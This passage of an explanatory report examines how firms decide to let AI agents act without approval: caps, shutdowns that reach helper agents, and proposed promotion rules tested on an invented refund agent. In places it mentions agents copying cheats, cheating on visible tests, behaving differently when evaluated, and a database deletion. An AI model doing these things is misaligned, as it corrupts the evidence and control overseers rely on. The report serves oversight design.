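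| 20 a minute | about 5 a day | 18 |
| 30 a minute | about 1 in 8 years | 27 |
| No automatic stop, half an hour to notice | none | 2,700 |

The higher cap is better here because it almost never stops the agent by mistake, although it lets through nine more wrong refunds. The false-stop figures assume that refunds arrive independently. Real refunds cluster, for example after a van breaks down, so a firm should set the cap from its own busiest days.

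Such a cap catches only faults that change the volume. An agent that gets a steady 1% of its actions wrong makes one error a minute and will never trigger it. Agents that copy a cheat from one another while working at their normal pace won't trigger it either. Someone still has to check a sample to find those errors.

A cap on the number of actions also does not prevent a single disastrous one, such as the PocketOS deletion. To guard against that, the firm needs a limit on how much one action can affect, or a delay that lets someone undo it.

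Random release of rejected actions and agents running at full speed both need a limit on total loss. The limit should count money as soon as an agent commits it. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count orders still waiting to trade. The limit should also cover all the agents together. If 40 agents can each refund £500 a day, a shared fault can cost £20,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its own limit.

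Stopping an agent must cancel its queued actions as well as prevent new ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Agents can also start helper agents, which may keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every helper, and that helpers expire after a set time in case the shutdown doesn't reach them.

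Returning to an earlier version is riskier than stopping, as Knight found when it removed the new code. A firm should halt the agent before looking for the cause. It should also test the earlier version before relying on it, because other systems may have changed since that version last ran.

### Effects that appear only in live use

Replays and shadow runs can't show how the world would react to the agent's own actions. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded, its orders made up more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A replay using recorded prices would have shown the excess orders but not the price changes they caused, so a loss estimate based on it would have been wrong.

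Customers also change their behavior when staff stop checking the agent's decisions. If someone finds a phrase that gets an undeserved refund and posts it on a forum, an agent working alone could pay hundreds of readers that afternoon. The requests recorded under human approval include none of these people, because the trick didn't work while staff were checking.

Other companies' agents are even harder to include in a test. A supplier's ordering agent might respond to a shop's price cut within seconds, prompting the shop's agent to cut again. The shop can simulate the supplier's agent, but it can't know when the supplier will change its agent's model or how the new model will respond. The shop can still limit how far its own agent may move a price in an hour, and the limit will hold whatever the supplier's agent does.

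## Promotion rules proposed in 2026, tried on one example

Caps and automatic stops limit the damage an agent can do once it acts alone, but a firm still has to decide when to let it do so. Many firms base that decision on little more than a cutoff, such as a 95% approval rate. Three papers published in 2026 propose fuller rules, and Singapore's official framework for agents covers the same decision.

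The invented refund agent from the opening section can be used to compare these rules. It got 60 of its 800 requests wrong, but reviewers stopped 45 of those errors and staff repaired another 10. Of its four failure rates (0.6%, 1.9%, 7.5% and 12%), 7.5% is the relevant one if the firm drops approval but staff keep handling the hard requests.

### Counting corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* promotes an agent one skill at a time. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts in a sandbox, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone while a person steps in for exceptions. The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of N consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. To move up, the agent must meet two conditions:

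correction rate now < correction rate three windows earlier

correction rate now ≤ a fixed limit

A person must also authorise the promotion on the record. If the firm has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must reach a set score as well. The paper gives no values for N, the limit or the score.

The firm would record 45 corrections in the refund agent's 800 proposals, or 5.6%. This rate matches none of the four failure rates because it includes the errors reviewers caught but not the 15 they missed. Counting the 10 later repairs as corrections would raise it to 6.9%, but the paper doesn't specify whether they count. Either rate would be over a 5% limit and under a 10% limit, so the rule doesn't settle whether to promote the agent.

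The improvement condition can also reward tired reviewers. Here the agent makes the same number of errors in each window:

| Window of 200 proposals | Agent's errors | Errors reviewers stopped | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 6% |
| Third | 15 | 10 | 5% |
| Fourth | 15 | 8 | 4% |

By the fourth window, the agent meets the improvement condition and a 5% limit without having improved at all.

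Chance can produce the same result. If reviewers stayed equally alert and the true correction rate stayed at 5.6%, a window of 200 would show a lower rate than the one three windows earlier about 46% of the time. The agent would have an 84% chance of meeting the condition at least once in three successive checks. Yet an agent that never needed a correction would never meet it, because its rate could not fall below zero. The firm would do better to drop this condition and rely on the limit.

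The automatic scorer is more useful because it also checks outputs that reviewers approved. If it found all 60 errors, the firm would get the 7.5% figure.

Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. But promotion removes most of the people who make corrections. Once the refund agent acts alone, all 60 errors go out. If staff still have time for only 10 repairs, the recorded correction rate is 1.3%, less than a quarter of what it was before, even though four times as many bad refunds are going out. The trigger works only if someone keeps checking a random sample of refunds.

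Nobody has tested the promotion rule on a real deployment. The paper's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per test, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. When the prompts switched to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. This is some evidence that a scorer can detect a drop in quality, but the pilot didn't involve promoting or demoting an agent.

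### Evidence that fits the new powers

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, asks whether the evidence covers the powers an agent is about to receive. Evidence counts only if it is valid (authentic and in date) and applies to current conditions. Tests of a trading agent in a calm market remain valid during a crash, but they no longer apply. The agent's owner sets the maximum range of its powers, and the evidence determines how much of that range the agent may use at a given time.

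A change that lets the agent do anything it couldn't do before has to pass a promotion test, even if the change also restricts it in other ways. A firm that doubled the largest refund an agent could issue but halved the number of refunds would need new evidence. The firm writes the test, for which Shajari suggests a minimum observation period, stress tests, an absence of critical violations and human approval, but sets no numbers. The agent can't judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

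For the refund agent, the result depends on how the firm describes the conditions behind its evidence. If it records that a reviewer checked every action, the 0.6% and 1.9% rates don't apply to an agent working without one. The 7.5% rate does apply, as long as staff keep handling the hard requests. The firm has no applicable evidence on those requests, so it has to refuse any promotion that includes them, even if it doesn't know that the overall rate would be 12%.

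This is the most useful idea in the three papers, but a careless firm could easily lose the benefit by recording only the model version and the type of request. The 0.6% would then count as applicable, and the agent may well pass. The framework also doesn't yet deal with the possibility that an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being evaluated. Shajari acknowledges that this can make evidence too favourable even when it is authentic, current and gathered in the right conditions.

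Demotion happens when evidence stops applying or when policy changes. In a simulated trading system, the market moved into a state the agent's tests hadn't covered. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could only propose practice trades for someone else to carry out. It regained its powers when the market returned to its earlier state. In another test, the software authorised an order before a demotion, then rejected it when it arrived afterwards. A firm with actions waiting in a queue needs this protection, but the protection can't undo an action that an outside bank or broker has irrevocably accepted.

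Given the same evidence, one policy in the simulation banned live trading and another allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The framework therefore gives a firm a way to organise its decision, but the firm still has to make it. Shajari tested demotion and recovery, though not on a real deployment, and did not test promotion to powers the agent hadn't held before.

### Proof that someone checked the code

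Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels for coding agents, with evidence required for each:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files with approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and how much work came back unchecked |
| 2 | Edit without approval of each step | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, unchecked work within a target, no leaked credentials |
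| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | At least 95% of completion claims verified on a set of test tasks, and a record of exact file versions passed between agents |
| 4 | Merge and deploy code | Tasks pass hidden tests, with a signed record of where each change came from |

"Verified" means that an independent check ran after the last edit, not that the code is correct. Khan and K S looked for such checks in 45 real coding sessions by one developer. Of 322 items that the agent edited code for and marked complete, only 136 (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim. That figure may be too high because the prototype counts failed checks as proof, or too low because it can't detect tests that the developer ran outside the agent.

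If the 800 refunds were coding tasks and the agent ran some check after each one, the verified share would be 100%, despite the 60 errors. Khan and K S plan to record whether each check passed. With perfect checks, the verified share would then be 740 out of 800, or 92.5%, and the agent would miss the 95% target. But a firm could still get its agent promoted by using weaker checks. If they caught only 40 of the 60 errors, the share would be exactly 95%, which meets the target.

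The hidden tests at level 4 are better because the agent can't tailor its work to them. They would show an error rate of about 7.5% if the test tasks resembled the 800 requests, or 12% if they included the hard requests in proportion. This level is also the closest to paying refunds without approval. But the pass mark depends on the class of task, so it is again unclear whether the agent would be promoted. The proposal also doesn't specify how many test tasks a firm needs.

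An agent would lose its level automatically if repeated test runs or live results crossed a limit, for instance after a model upgrade. The sessions provide data on how often agents check their work, but the promotion levels are only a proposal. The test tasks, hidden tests and software to enforce the levels don't exist yet.

### Singapore's official guidance

IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, describes four levels of human involvement. A person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps and failures, or observes and perhaps audits the work later. The framework advises firms to expand an agent's use gradually, by adding users, tools or systems. The refund agent might move to the third level, with a person approving only payments above a set amount.

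The guidance has no numerical threshold for that move. It recommends tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions, which would be the same 5.6% here. But IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, whereas *The Digital Apprentice* treats it as a reason to promote. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would help a firm tell which interpretation is right.

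There is no fixed trigger for demotion either. Serious alerts may justify halting the agent until a person investigates, and a new model or a change in autonomy may require a full review.

This is the only one of the four with an example from a large real deployment. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. The next phase extends access to other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech used the first phase to fix network problems and reduce the number of approval prompts. The case shows that a staged rollout is practical, but IMDA gives no error rates or pass mark, so readers can't tell whether GovTech expanded at the right time.

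### When success means approval

A firm that judges an agent by how often reviewers correct it may also train it on those corrections. In *The Digital Apprentice*, each correction can steer the agent's later answers within hours. The agent will learn to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice. If nobody notices that its refunds ignore a discount, it can keep making that mistake while its correction rate falls.

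The firm should instead count an action as wrong if a reviewer rightly rejected it, if someone later reversed it because of an error, or if a careful audit found a mistake. Suppose it audits 100 of the refund agent's 755 approved actions and finds two bad ones. That suggests reviewers missed about 15 errors, which, added to the 45 they caught, makes about 60. But 100 actions is a small sample, so the agent's error rate could be from about 6% to 12%. Auditing 400 actions and finding eight bad ones would narrow the range to about 6% to 9%.

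### When evidence goes out of date

Evidence about an agent can stop applying even if the agent's name and job stay the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that keeps its underlying model but updates its memory and learns a new way to place orders. Earlier test results are still accurate for the old version but may be of little use in judging the new one. If reviewers' corrections also change how an agent behaves, outputs collected over a single period may come from several versions.

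Evidence also stops applying when the mix of cases changes, as when a driverless car moves from quiet suburbs to downtown. Stability Solutions, a software company described in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages and remove attacks and attempts to extract secrets before its public-facing agent reads them. The company expects to drop this step as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. But a clean record on vetted messages doesn't cover the ones employees remove, so the company would have to test the agent on those separately.

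Discarding all evidence after every change would be too strict. A firm that edits its agent's instructions every week and receives 200 requests a week could never collect 300 cases from one version. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and possibly a full review for a new model. That is sensible, but small edits can change how an agent behaves. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even a light review should therefore repeat a fixed set of tasks, including some that earlier versions got wrong.

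### Promotion after the first clean streak

A simpler rule might promote an agent after 20 clean actions in a row. If its true error rate is 5% and errors are independent, the chance that it passes on the first attempt is

0.95^20 = 0.36, or 36%

If a firm tests 100 skills this way, each with a 5% error rate, it will promote about 36 of them at once. Repeated attempts make passing much more likely. The firm might test separate blocks of 20 actions, or restart the count after each error and promote the agent as soon as it reaches 20:

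| Actions so far | Passed at least one separate block of 20 | Reached any 20 clean actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 40 | 59% | 72% |
| 60 | 74% | 89% |
| 100 | 89% | 98% |

If the count restarts after each error, the agent needs only 36 actions on average to earn promotion.

The definition of "clean" matters too. The refund agent gets 7.5% of its requests wrong, so it has a 21% chance of 20 correct actions in a row. If the firm counts only the failures a manager sees, which occur in 0.6% of requests, the chance of 20 "clean" actions in a row is 88%.

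Requiring a longer streak would stop more bad agents. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of 59 clean actions in a row, but one with a 1% error rate would pass only 55% of the time. The firm would do better to fix the number of actions in advance and allow a few errors. If it audits 200 actions and accepts at most four errors, the worse agent passes about 3% of the time and the better one about 95%. The firm still has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each new attempt.

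### The case for simple rules

A support manager can apply the 20-action rule without a statistician, and staff are more likely to follow a rule they can remember. It also takes very little time, whereas a careful audit of 200 actions, at two minutes each, takes nearly seven hours.

Quick demotion can make up for much of the rule's inaccuracy. Suppose the firm returns an agent to approval after its first error. An agent with a 5% error rate makes that error after 20 actions on average, so each wrong promotion causes about one bad refund. The agent then needs another 36 actions to regain its promotion. In the long run, it acts alone about 36% of the time and makes one unreviewed error in every 56 actions, compared with one in 20 if nobody demoted it. For small refunds, that may well be better than a long audit.

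The constant switching would annoy staff. To reduce it, *The Digital Apprentice* proposes demoting an agent for a high correction rate instead of a single error. Shajari suggests a cooling-off period and says demotion may reasonably be faster than promotion.

All this depends on staff noticing errors quickly. If they notice only one error in three, the agent makes three errors on average before it loses its promotion. If they take 30 days to notice an error and the agent handles 100 requests a day, it will make about 150 errors before they notice the first.

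Quick demotion is therefore a poor defence for actions that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting a database or sending money that the firm can't recover. It also fails when harm appears late, as it can with a wrongly renewed prescription. A wrongly refused refund is easy to reverse, but the customer may give up, and then nothing triggers the demotion. An agent that takes thousands of actions an hour can do too much damage before a person responds. For actions like these, a firm should keep requiring approval until it has good evidence for promotion.
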